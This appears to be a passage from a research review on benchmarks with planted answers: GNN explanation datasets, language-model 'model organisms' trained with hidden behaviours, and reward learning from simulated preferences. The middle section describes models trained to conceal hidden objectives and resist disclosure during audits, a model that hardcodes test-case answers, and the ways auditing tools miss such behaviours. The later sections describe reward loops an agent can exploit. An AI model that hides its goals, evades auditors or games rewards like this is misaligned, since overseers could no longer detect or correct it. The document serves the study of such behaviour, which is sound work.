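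Some evidence also favours the motif benchmarks. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explainers by whether removing the part they highlight changes the GNN's prediction, and whether that part alone preserves it. On three datasets, including two standard motif benchmarks, these scores correlated strongly with scores based on the planted answer. Scoring explainers against the motifs may therefore rank them reasonably well on those datasets. But this doesn't show that any particular GNN uses the motif, and the two kinds of score could disagree when the data contain a shortcut, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

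Newer benchmarks fix only some of the problems. Faber and colleagues proposed three datasets designed to avoid the pitfalls they had described. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) then tested an explainer that replaces the GNN with a much simpler model and explains that model. The explainer scored 94.0% and 99.5% on two of the three datasets, so even these may be so easy that they don't separate good explainers from mediocre ones. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that choosing nodes or edges at random can recover the planted answer in some older benchmarks. It offers new datasets, on which eight leading explainers failed when the planted explanation was large.

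*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) makes the data more realistic by using real molecules, with tasks for which the reason behind each label is known. The GNN may still base its predictions on something else.

### Testing whether the network uses the motif

Researchers can often test the answer key by changing the input to the trained GNN:

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| One class is the default | Remove that class's motif and see whether the prediction stays the same |
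| Part of the motif is enough | Replace the house with a square or a triangle |
| The GNN relies on the base graph | Attach the same motif to different base graphs |

These checks can mislead because a graph with a piece missing may look unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction could change for that reason alone. *GInX-Eval* (2023) therefore removes the highlighted edges from the data and trains the GNN again. If accuracy hardly falls, the edges were not essential to the task. The paper also runs this test on the planted motif, on its inverse (which treats every edge outside the motif as important) and on random edges. If removing the motif lowers accuracy no more than removing random edges does, the motif is a poor standard for judging explanations.

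Retraining can mislead in the other direction, because it produces a different network. The first GNN may have relied on the motif even if the retrained one does equally well using something else. Removing the mixing matrix and retraining worked well for compressed computation because the question was whether the task itself leads networks to compute in superposition. To find out what a particular GNN uses, researchers need to test that GNN as well.

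Comparing several training runs can also show that an answer key is doubtful. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* studied GNNs that produce an explanation along with each prediction. Networks that differed only in their random starting point gave inconsistent explanations, mainly because the explanations could include parts of the graph that weren't needed. Averaging over several networks reduced the problem. If the explanations still differ after that, a single planted motif is unlikely to be the right answer for all the networks.

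## Language models trained to have a hidden behaviour

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test methods for finding it. The behaviour might be flattering users, giving false advice about baking cakes, or favouring one country in discussions of foreign policy. Researchers can check that the training worked by prompting the model and counting how often the behaviour appears, but this doesn't show how the network stores the behaviour. If the training leaves traces that ordinary training would not, an auditing method can score well just by finding them.

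### Planting a behaviour and searching for it

Researchers usually start with a finished chatbot and finetune it, which means training it further on new data. Three kinds of data are common:

| Method | What the model trains on | Example for a false belief about cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript distillation | conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour | the assistant tells a user to bake at 450°F |
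| Synthetic document finetuning | invented articles and reports that describe the behaviour or assume the false fact | a baking article treats 450°F as standard |
| Preference training | pairs of answers, with the one that shows the behaviour marked as better | an answer with 450°F beats the same answer with 350°F |

An auditor then gets the model and tries to work out what the designers planted. Black-box methods use only the model's input and output text, while white-box methods also read or change its activations. For example, the logit lens converts activations from inside the network into the words they would produce at the final layer. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model writes, to see how the text changes. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Auditors can also do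 model diffing, which applies these tools to the difference in activations between the finetuned model and an earlier version of it.

In an auditing game, one team plants an objective in a model, and other teams try to find out what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of pleasing reward models and to conceal that objective. Three of the four searching teams identified it, with sparse autoencoders among their tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that such games need human auditors, who can't play again once they know the answer. Later tests have therefore often replaced the human teams with an agent, a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments.

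### Traces on unrelated text

Early results from model organisms made white-box methods look very promising. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that the organisms themselves might partly explain these results. They studied 33 organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some stated false facts as true, some gave bad advice, some played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

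Their method looks for the planted behaviour in text that has nothing to do with it:

1. Run the original model and the finetuned model on 10,000 random passages.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's middle-layer activation from the finetuned model's. Average the result over all passages to get a vector δ for each position.
3. Convert each δ into words, using the logit lens and a similar technique called Patchscope.
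4. Add a scaled copy of δ to the finetuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated prompts.

For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the words in step 3 included "Culinary". When the researchers asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". Across the organisms, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words at the most informative position were relevant to the training data.

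The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the finetuning was for. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally required the broad topic or objective, and higher grades required details. An agent without the activation results received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Agents could also send further prompts to both the original and the finetuned model:

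| What the agent received | Further prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues report that agents given the activation results did more than twice as well as the baseline on the broad objective and over 30 times better on details. The second figure is imprecise because the baseline score on details is close to zero, but the advantage is clearly large. An agent that had the activation results but could send no further prompts did much better than one without them that could send 50.

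Their explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards cakes all the time, whatever the input. On other text this would be a mistake, but the training data contain no other text to correct it. To test the idea, they removed the difference between the two models along δ and left everything else unchanged:

h_new = h_ft − P(h_ft − h_orig), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

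Here h_ft and h_orig are the activations of the finetuned and original models, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. Removing this part made all three tested models worse at predicting their finetuning data, as the explanation implies. It also made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but the same happened when the researchers swapped activations along unrelated directions, so the test was inconclusive for that model.

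The traces seem to be specific to narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace after broad chat training, and weaker traces after training on a somewhat wider domain. For five of the false-fact behaviours, they also compared the organisms with versions of the models from before chat training. This difference also included everything the models had learned in chat training, but the agent still identified the planted topic about as well.

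Narrow finetuning favours methods that compare activations. These methods work best when training shifts the activations in the same direction on every input, and narrow finetuning produces such a shift. High scores on narrowly finetuned models are therefore poor evidence that the same methods would find a behaviour that arose during broad training.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

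Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench partly to avoid depending on a single way of making organisms. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than most in the earlier study. One model opposes AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained the model on either 3,000 transcripts that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations, or 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 showed it.

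The finetuned models often described their hidden behaviour when asked, which would make auditing too easy, so the researchers trained them further not to disclose it. One version of this training used only examples of acceptable answers, while a stronger version also used examples of answers to avoid. Combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training against disclosure gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

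An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
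| Generating the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's answer begins, with the same help | 51.6% |
| None (the default) | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools are all black-box methods. Without the second model's help they scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, about the same as the default, so most of their advantage came from generating many varied prompts. The results for white-box tools depended heavily on how the researchers had made the organism. This table gives the average change from the default for the five white-box tools, in percentage points:

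| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against disclosure | Stronger training against disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 (40.2% to 46.9%) | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | +0.9 (33.5% to 34.4%) | −3.8 |

White-box tools would have appeared to help in a benchmark with only the top left cell, and to do harm in one with only the right-hand column. Part of the difference between the columns may arise because the researchers tuned the tools on 12 organisms, all with the weaker training against disclosure. Some of the reported successes come from those same organisms.

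The winning black-box tool also benefits from a match between how it works and how some of the models were trained. It has the model continue plain text, and half of the models had learned their behaviour from plain-text documents that described it. Among those models, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the ones with weaker training against disclosure and 82.6% on the ones with stronger training. Its overall rate was 58.0% and the four groups of models are the same size, so it averaged only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. On transcript-trained models with the stronger training against disclosure, no tool beat the default by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than the default.

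A tool can score low even when it finds something. In about two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic plain-text tool, the agent never used it. On a model that cheats at programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. AuditBench therefore measures the tool and the agent together, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

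The answer key can also be incomplete. The researchers did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so an agent could report a real problem and still fail because nobody had planted it.

### Organisms matched on strength

Differences between organisms are hard to interpret if some show their planted behaviour more often than others. A model that mentions submarines in 80% of its answers about war should be easier to audit than one that does so in 25%, whatever the training method. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore matched the organisms in *The Model Organism Lottery* on quirk expression rate, the share of responses to relevant prompts that show the behaviour.

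The researchers made 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The three behaviours were believing eight false facts about cake baking, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the different versions of each organism had similar expression rates, around 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. They also checked that the behaviours rarely appeared in answers to unrelated prompts.

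Six of the seven training methods finetuned a finished model on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, which the researchers call integrated training, is closer to how a behaviour might arise by accident. OLMo's developers published the data for every stage of its training, including one that used about 378,000 preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues repeated that stage with some pairs changed or added, always less than 2.5% of the total, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else that stage taught it.

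Even among organisms of similar strength, some were much easier to read than others. The table below shows the submarine organisms based on OLMo. The last column gives the total probability the logit lens assigned to quirk-related words when applied to activation differences from general chat data.

| Training method | Expression rate | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 75.2% | 0.69 |
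| Transcripts with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Preference pairs | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Preference pairs with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.10 |
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 0.03 |

The integrated organism showed the quirk slightly more often than the transcript-trained one, but its score was about one-twentieth as high. The integrated organisms also had the lowest or nearly the lowest scores with activation oracles and steering. On the Italian food organisms, however, the logit lens score was highest for the integrated version. The ranking of training methods also changed between behaviours, and often between OLMo and Gemma.

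Even with the same method, the data affected the results. When the researchers rebuilt the submarine organisms with entirely synthetic preference pairs and transcripts, the logit lens and steering generally revealed less. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake organisms, whose hidden behaviour was hard to detect anyway.

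### Students of other organisms

The researchers also trained 96 "students" on answers written by other models. Each student started from a clean copy of the base model its teacher didn't use, so a Gemma student learned from an OLMo teacher and vice versa. They chose this setup because earlier work had found that a student with the same base model as its teacher can pick up traits through hidden signals in the text. They again matched expression rates. They reported results for 87 of the students, excluding one that wrote incoherently and eight whose teachers were submarine organisms trained on documents. The OLMo versions of those teachers had been too easy to audit without white-box tools, and the researchers left out the Gemma versions for consistency.

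In the test of activation oracles, the oracle received activation differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model that did not know the quirk then tried to guess it from the oracle's descriptions. Accuracy was 41.1% for the trained organisms and 16.3% for students of trained teachers. It was 28.9% for students of transcript-trained teachers, 21.7% for those of document-trained teachers and 5.6% for those of preference-trained teachers.

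Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original organisms are easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style. Students learn the quirk from the teacher's ordinary answers, so they may never acquire that style. This explanation fits most of the results, but distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. Twelve students whose teachers had been instructed but not trained to show the behaviour were comparatively easy to read, perhaps because the behaviour sometimes appeared in the students' answers to unrelated prompts or was easier to spot from the answers alone.

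Distilled students are useful as hard test cases and take little compute to train. Integrated training took about four hours on four high-end processors, compared with about half an hour on one processor for ordinary finetuning. But an organism can be hard to audit without being realistic. The students learned from a narrow set of prompts, as the original organisms did, and nobody knows how readable a behaviour would be if it had developed by accident in a commercial model. Integrated training has a better claim to realism because it reproduces a real stage of a model's development, though only one.

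### Does diluting the training data remove the traces?

If overfitting to a narrow topic causes the traces, adding unrelated data should reduce them. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding web text to 40,000 documents about false facts. One web page for every ten documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. They recommended that designers mix in as much unrelated data as they can while still planting the behaviour.

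Szablewski and colleagues found no such consistent effect. They compared eight pairs of OLMo organisms with similar expression rates. In each pair, half of one organism's training data was unrelated. This dilution substantially lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two pairs, substantially raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

One likely reason is that Minder and colleagues did not hold the strength of the planted belief constant. As they added web text, the models also learned the false facts less well. This drop was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces disappeared fastest. Adding web text may therefore have reduced the traces partly by weakening the belief. This can't be the full explanation, since the other two models kept much more of the belief and still lost most of their traces.

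Matching the strength also complicates the comparison, because a diluted organism may need more training to reach the same expression rate. The diluted version of the cake organism trained on preference pairs used about 6,750 pairs about cakes, compared with about 2,700 for the undiluted version. The diluted version of the Italian food organism trained on documents used about 580 relevant documents, compared with 224 for the undiluted version, and the diluted version's learning rate was twice as high. The extra training could have restored some of the traces that dilution removed. In other comparisons, the diluted organism was trained on slightly fewer relevant examples, so these differences in training could also help explain why the results went in both directions.

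The studies also differed in several other ways:

- Szablewski and colleagues used no more than about 1,400 documents for any document-trained OLMo organism, compared with 40,000 in the earlier study. Minder and colleagues had found that using fewer documents also weakens the traces, so there may have been less for dilution to remove.
- The earlier study diluted its data with web text and then looked for traces on ordinary text of a similar kind. The later study took most of its measurements on chat data.
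- For transcripts and preference pairs, the later study diluted the data with a chat dataset in which about 36% of the entries turned out to be duplicates. Repeated examples may have been less effective at counteracting the narrow topic.
- The clearest results in the later study come from activation oracles, which the earlier study did not use. The logit lens results that rose above the noise moderately favoured the view that dilution hides a quirk, which is closer to the earlier finding.

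No experiment has separated these explanations. A useful one would vary the amount of unrelated data while keeping the number of relevant examples fixed, and repeat this at several levels of strength. Until then, designers can't assume that a diluted organism is a harder or more realistic test.

### Organisms with damaged abilities

Matching organisms on the planted behaviour doesn't control for other changes that finetuning may have made. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms and found that some had become worse at ordinary conversation. Two cake organisms had the same behaviour rate, but one answered general questions normally while the other kept repeating itself.

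The logit lens tended to work better on organisms that had kept more of the original model's abilities, although bad training might be expected to leave obvious marks that make auditing easier. The logit lens score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with performance on a general knowledge test and 0.61 with chat quality. A white-box method could therefore fail on a model organism partly because the training had damaged the model.

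This relationship varied when Wang and colleagues made their own organisms by training Llama 3.1 8B to let a patient's gender, age or race influence its answers to medical questions. Among organisms with the race bias, the activations of those with higher medical accuracy revealed more about the bias. Among organisms with the gender bias, the activations of those with better chat quality revealed less. All of these results are correlations, so they don't show that damage causes the differences, but they do show that two organisms with the same expression rate can be poor substitutes for each other.

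Wang and colleagues add a reason to be careful with dilution. In all six comparisons, mixing in chat data made the model's step-by-step reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. Some organisms had picked up habits from the added data, such as writing in bullet points. Their undiluted organisms had almost no readable traces of the kind Minder and colleagues described, so dilution had few to remove.

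They recommend preference training followed by moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained.

A q of 1 leaves the organism unchanged and a q of 0 restores the original model. In one organism with the age bias, reducing q to 0.8 left the behaviour about as frequent as before, while a q of 0.6 or less made it too rare. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning improved as q fell. Reducing q is a practical way to limit the damage, but closeness to the original model is only a rough guide to realism, because a model that had acquired a bias during normal development might differ from a version without it in many other ways.

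### The case for keeping model organisms

Model organisms are still useful because researchers know which behaviours were planted in them. With a real model, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers can also test many tools on the same organisms without recruiting new human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues did this and found that an agent can have useful evidence and still miss the behaviour.

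How realistic an organism needs to be also depends on its purpose. *Three types of model organism* (2026) distinguishes worst-case organisms, which make a problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety method; natural organisms, which show how a failure could plausibly arise in realistic training; and constructed organisms, which researchers build to have the phenomenon they want to study. A worst-case organism can be useful without resembling any model a company would produce. But researchers who want to estimate how often an auditing method would succeed on commercial models need something much closer to a natural organism.

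Failures on easy organisms can be informative too. Szablewski and colleagues' white-box methods often missed the quirk even when they could compare the organism with its ancestor, which auditors of a real model often can't do because they have no suitable earlier version. When the researchers tried sparse autoencoders on unrelated prompts, only one of 12 organisms scored above the level expected from noise. These results give some reason to doubt the methods, but the organisms were small and the researchers used a single ready-made autoencoder.

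Model size and the choice of behaviour limit what these tests can show about dangerous models. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that models with a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated behaviours such as deception. Nothing about a preference for Italian food would lead a model to behave differently during an audit, either. AuditBench uses a much larger model and more worrying behaviours, but its models play a fictional character, and a system prompt identifies them as PRISM-4 during the audit. They also had to be trained separately to resist disclosure, and this resistance may work differently from concealment that a model developed on its own.

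Narrow training also gives a model no feedback on how to behave outside the narrow topic, so it can develop unusual habits there, as Cloud and Slocum point out in *narrow finetuning is different* (2025). Researchers at Arcadia Alignment have likewise called for more natural model organisms in the 2026 post *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*. Szablewski and colleagues expect that behaviours planted earlier in training would be harder to detect, because later training would mix them more thoroughly with everything else the model learns, but they have not yet tested this.

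## Reward learning tested on simulated preferences

A reward-learning benchmark usually plants a reward function, which scores each step of an agent's behaviour. A simulated person generates the data by comparing pieces of behaviour using that function, and the method has to recover the function from the comparisons. Some tests with language models use a trained "gold" reward model as the judge, but in robotics and games the simulated person is usually a short formula, often the same one the method assumes.

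### Learning a reward from choices

Suppose researchers want a robot to walk well but can't write down what good walking is. They can show a person two short clips of the robot, called segments, and ask which is better. After many such questions, they look for a reward function that explains the answers. This requires a preference model, a formula for the probability that someone with a given reward function would choose one segment over the other. The learner picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely, which means minimising

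loss = −(average of log P(the segment the person chose)).

A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot to collect as much of the learned reward as possible.

Because human answers are slow to collect, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning rewards from preferences, simulates the person. It takes tasks that already have a reward function, hides the function from the learner, and uses it both to generate the choices and to score the trained agent.

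Some papers openly use the same preference model to simulate people and to learn from them. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) notes that its simulated people choose according to the model the learner assumes, although the learner doesn't know how consistent their choices are. The simulator in *From Weights to Words* (2026) "instantiates the generative model implicit in our inference procedure", which is close to an inverse crime.

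### Two models of how people choose

The usual preference model looks only at partial return, the sum R of the rewards within a segment:

P(choose segment 1) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

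regret = V*(start) − (R + V*(end)),

P(choose segment 1) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Regret is how much return an agent loses by not acting optimally. When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues compare each action's expected return with that of the best action, so the best action has no regret even when its outcome is unlucky.

Their main example is a grid in which every step costs 1 point until the agent reaches a goal. One segment takes two steps away from the goal and the other takes two steps towards it. If both start d steps from the goal, the values are:

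| | Away from the goal | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V* at the start | −d | −d |
| V* at the end | −(d + 2) | −(d − 2) |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The partial-return model gives each segment a probability of σ(0), or 50%. The regret model gives the segment that approaches the goal a probability of σ(4), or about 98%.

### Each model learns from itself

Knox and colleagues first tested how well each model would work if people followed it exactly. They generated 100 small tasks in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery, and created segments by choosing a starting place and three actions at random. They used each model to label the same pairs of segments, then used that model to learn a reward function from its labels. They counted how often the resulting behaviour was near-optimal, meaning it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and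 the best possible behaviour scores 1.

The regret model succeeded in more tasks at every dataset size, whether or not the choices were noisy. But no people took part, and each learner was trained only on choices generated by its own formula. The results would have been the same even if everyone chose by partial return or at random, so the experiment can't show which model describes people.

The experiment does show how much each kind of choice reveals about the reward. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning w or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if w is more than 10. Someone who always chooses the higher partial return ranks winning first, the safe option second and losing last, whether w is 9 or 11, so their choices can't reveal whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who chooses by regret prefers the gamble when w is 11,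 even if it loses, and the safe option when w is 9.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret always contain enough information to find the optimal behaviour, while choices based on partial return sometimes don't. This is a reason to want people to choose by regret, but it isn't evidence that they do. The match between labels and learner can also favour regret in other papers. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), for example, tests a regret-based learner on labels calculated from estimated regret.

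### The same models on human choices

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery task on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. Participants drove the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

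The regret model predicted these choices better than partial return did, but it left a lot unexplained. Its loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for always guessing 50%. The regret model gave the option people chose a typical probability of roughly 57%, and partial return gave it roughly 54%.

Both models learned near-optimal driving from about 180 or more human choices. With 18 to 90 choices, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model. The researchers collected some of the choices specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without them, so the comparison wasn't biased against it.

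The researchers also planted a reward function in this experiment, by teaching participants what everything was worth. But the rule for turning rewards into choices came from the participants, whereas the first experiment had assumed it. The main limitation is that all the choices concerned a single map on which every action had a predictable result.

### Mistaking regret for reward

If people choose by regret, it seems surprising that learners based on partial return have worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* by generating choices from regret and using them to train a learner that assumes partial return.

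Such a learner ends up estimating each action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. In the grid example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards will still go straight to the goal. Knox and colleagues proved that exact advantages always preserve the optimal behaviour, so this mismatch can be harmless.

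The learner may get all the values wrong by the same amount. Adding a constant to every step changes the totals of two equally long segments equally, so the learner can't detect the constant from the choices. Suppose the learned values in the grid are 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Stepping away and back earns 1, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating these two steps and never reaching the goal.

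The researchers checked this in 1,080 runs on small grids. They compared an agent that maximised the total of the learned values over time with one that took the highest-valued action in each state. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether going round a loop earned a positive total and whether the optimal behaviour was to finish the task.

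Letting some segments continue after the task ends, with a reward of 0, helps determine the constant, but Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing can remain. They generated all the choices from regret, so these experiments don't cover the opposite mismatch, in which people choose by partial return and the learner assumes regret.

### Making simulated people less perfect

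Lee and colleagues tried to make benchmarks more realistic by giving the simulated person human weaknesses. B-Pref has six simulated teachers, all based on summed reward:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always chooses the higher sum |
| Stochastic | chooses with the probability given by the partial-return model |
| Mistake | gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | declines to answer if both sums are too low |
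| Equal | calls the segments equal if the sums are close |
| Myopic | gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The two algorithms tested, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, both assume the partial-return model. Both often did badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, even though the stochastic teacher follows exactly the formula they assume. On a task with a four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle, which answered every question correctly.

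In the grid example, both segments earn −1 at every step, so none of the six teachers has a reason to prefer the one that approaches the goal. An algorithm could cope well with all six and still infer the wrong preferences for people who care about where a path leads. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still adds B-Pref's errors to its scripted users to make them more like real people.

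### Which errors ruin the learned reward

Research on inferring rewards from people's actions, rather than from their comparisons of segments, gives a more general account of which errors matter. Researchers in this field often assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better actions more often but not always, with a parameter β controlling how consistent they are.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about people's behaviour a learner can tolerate with unlimited data. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality but has the wrong β, it still ranks all possible behaviours correctly. If people depart from the Boltzmann formula in other ways, it still finds the optimal behaviour as long as they try every action sometimes and the best actions most often. These guarantees don't hold for a learner that assumes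 people always act optimally.

None of the standard models guarantees the right answer if the learner is wrong about what people's actions lead to or how much people discount the future. For example, suppose someone can have a reward of 1 now or 10 after five steps, and each step of delay halves a reward's value to them. The later reward is worth 10 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.31, so they take the 1. A learner that assumes they discount by 1% per step would infer that the later reward is less than 1/0.99⁵, or about 1.05, and more observations of the same choice would make it more confident in that conclusion.

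These theorems require the optimal behaviour or ranking to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate expect that a small error in the discount would usually lead to similar behaviour, but leave the analysis to later work. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured the size of errors. They first proved that a tiny error in the model of the person can ruin the learned reward. The proof changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

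Their second result is more encouraging. If θ* contains the true reward parameters and θ̃ the learned ones, then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the assumed behaviour differs from the person's behaviour in the states the person visits. The bound requires a condition called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Intuitively, raising the reward for an option must not make the person less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation example that breaks this condition.

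Other simulated people were short-sighted, misunderstood how their actions worked or were still learning the task. In these tests, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the learned reward. The same happened with a program that imitated 10 people playing a Moon-landing game. These results are reassuring, but each task had only one unknown number to learn, such as the position of the landing pad, and real reward functions can go wrong in many more ways.

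Other work found that systematic errors can have severe effects. In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), learners that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality did far worse than learners that knew about the irrationality. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers learners that are wrong about which options a person had. For example, if a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly assess a cheaper one, a learner might conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the learner moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

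Random mistakes and systematic errors need different tests because more data can average out many random mistakes but can't correct a false assumption about what people know or how far ahead they look. A benchmark that only adds noise to the choices mostly tests for the less serious problem.

### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the learner to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They wanted people to keep the same reward function but express it according to a rule the researchers chose.

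In one experiment, the researchers showed participants each segment's partial return or regret beside the segment. In another, they taught participants to calculate one of these numbers and base their choices on it. They also trained some participants on the delivery task and then tested them on a different game. The simplest intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

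| Intervention | Target model | People in the group | Choices fit the target better? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | partial return | 39 | yes | yes |
| Display the number | regret | 43 | yes | yes |
| Training | partial return | 10 | yes | no |
| Training | regret | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new game | partial return | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new game | regret | 10 | no | yes |
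| New question | partial return | 9 | slightly | yes |
| New question | regret | 9 | not significantly | yes |

The last column is less certain because the researchers judged it by comparing performance curves, without a statistical test. Still, the results show that a better fit to a preference model doesn't guarantee a better reward. Training people to use partial return moved their choices towards that model, but the learned rewards got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the decline to partial return not revealing some facts about the reward.

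Training people to use regret had no clear effect on their choices in the new game, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. But the regret model fitted even untrained participants' choices in that game better than the partial return model fitted the choices of participants trained to use partial return. Partial return seems to require a bigger change in how people naturally choose.

This approach has an advantage over simulation because the people who provide the real data can receive the same training. If the training works, success with simulated choices would be relevant to those people. Nobody knows yet whether it would work when people have to express their own values, because the researchers in these experiments first taught participants the reward function.

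### Recent tests with human data

Researchers sometimes check the simulation directly by running the same method on simulated and human choices. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) found that labels from crowdworkers were competitive with simulated ones in most of its environments. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with simulated teachers and 75.5 with human ones across seven datasets. On one walking task, however, the score fell from 108.1 with simulated teachers to 90.8 with human ones. Simulated choices can thus be a fair guide to average performance but misleading about a particular task.

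Human choices can also differ from the planted reward for good reasons. A high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect to a viewer. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which includes a study with five volunteers, gives an example in which most preferred the segment with the lower return. The interface showed each segment's return to help with close cases. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that showing people the return shifts their preferences towards the higher-scoring segment, so volunteers who couldn't see it might have chosen the lower-return segment more often.

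Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked people to rate single pieces of behaviour instead of comparing two. Their method beat an earlier rating-based one on both simulated and human ratings, even though the human ratings varied substantially between participants. These results are better evidence for the method than the simulations alone, but its theoretical guarantees assume that each person sorts behaviour by return without error.

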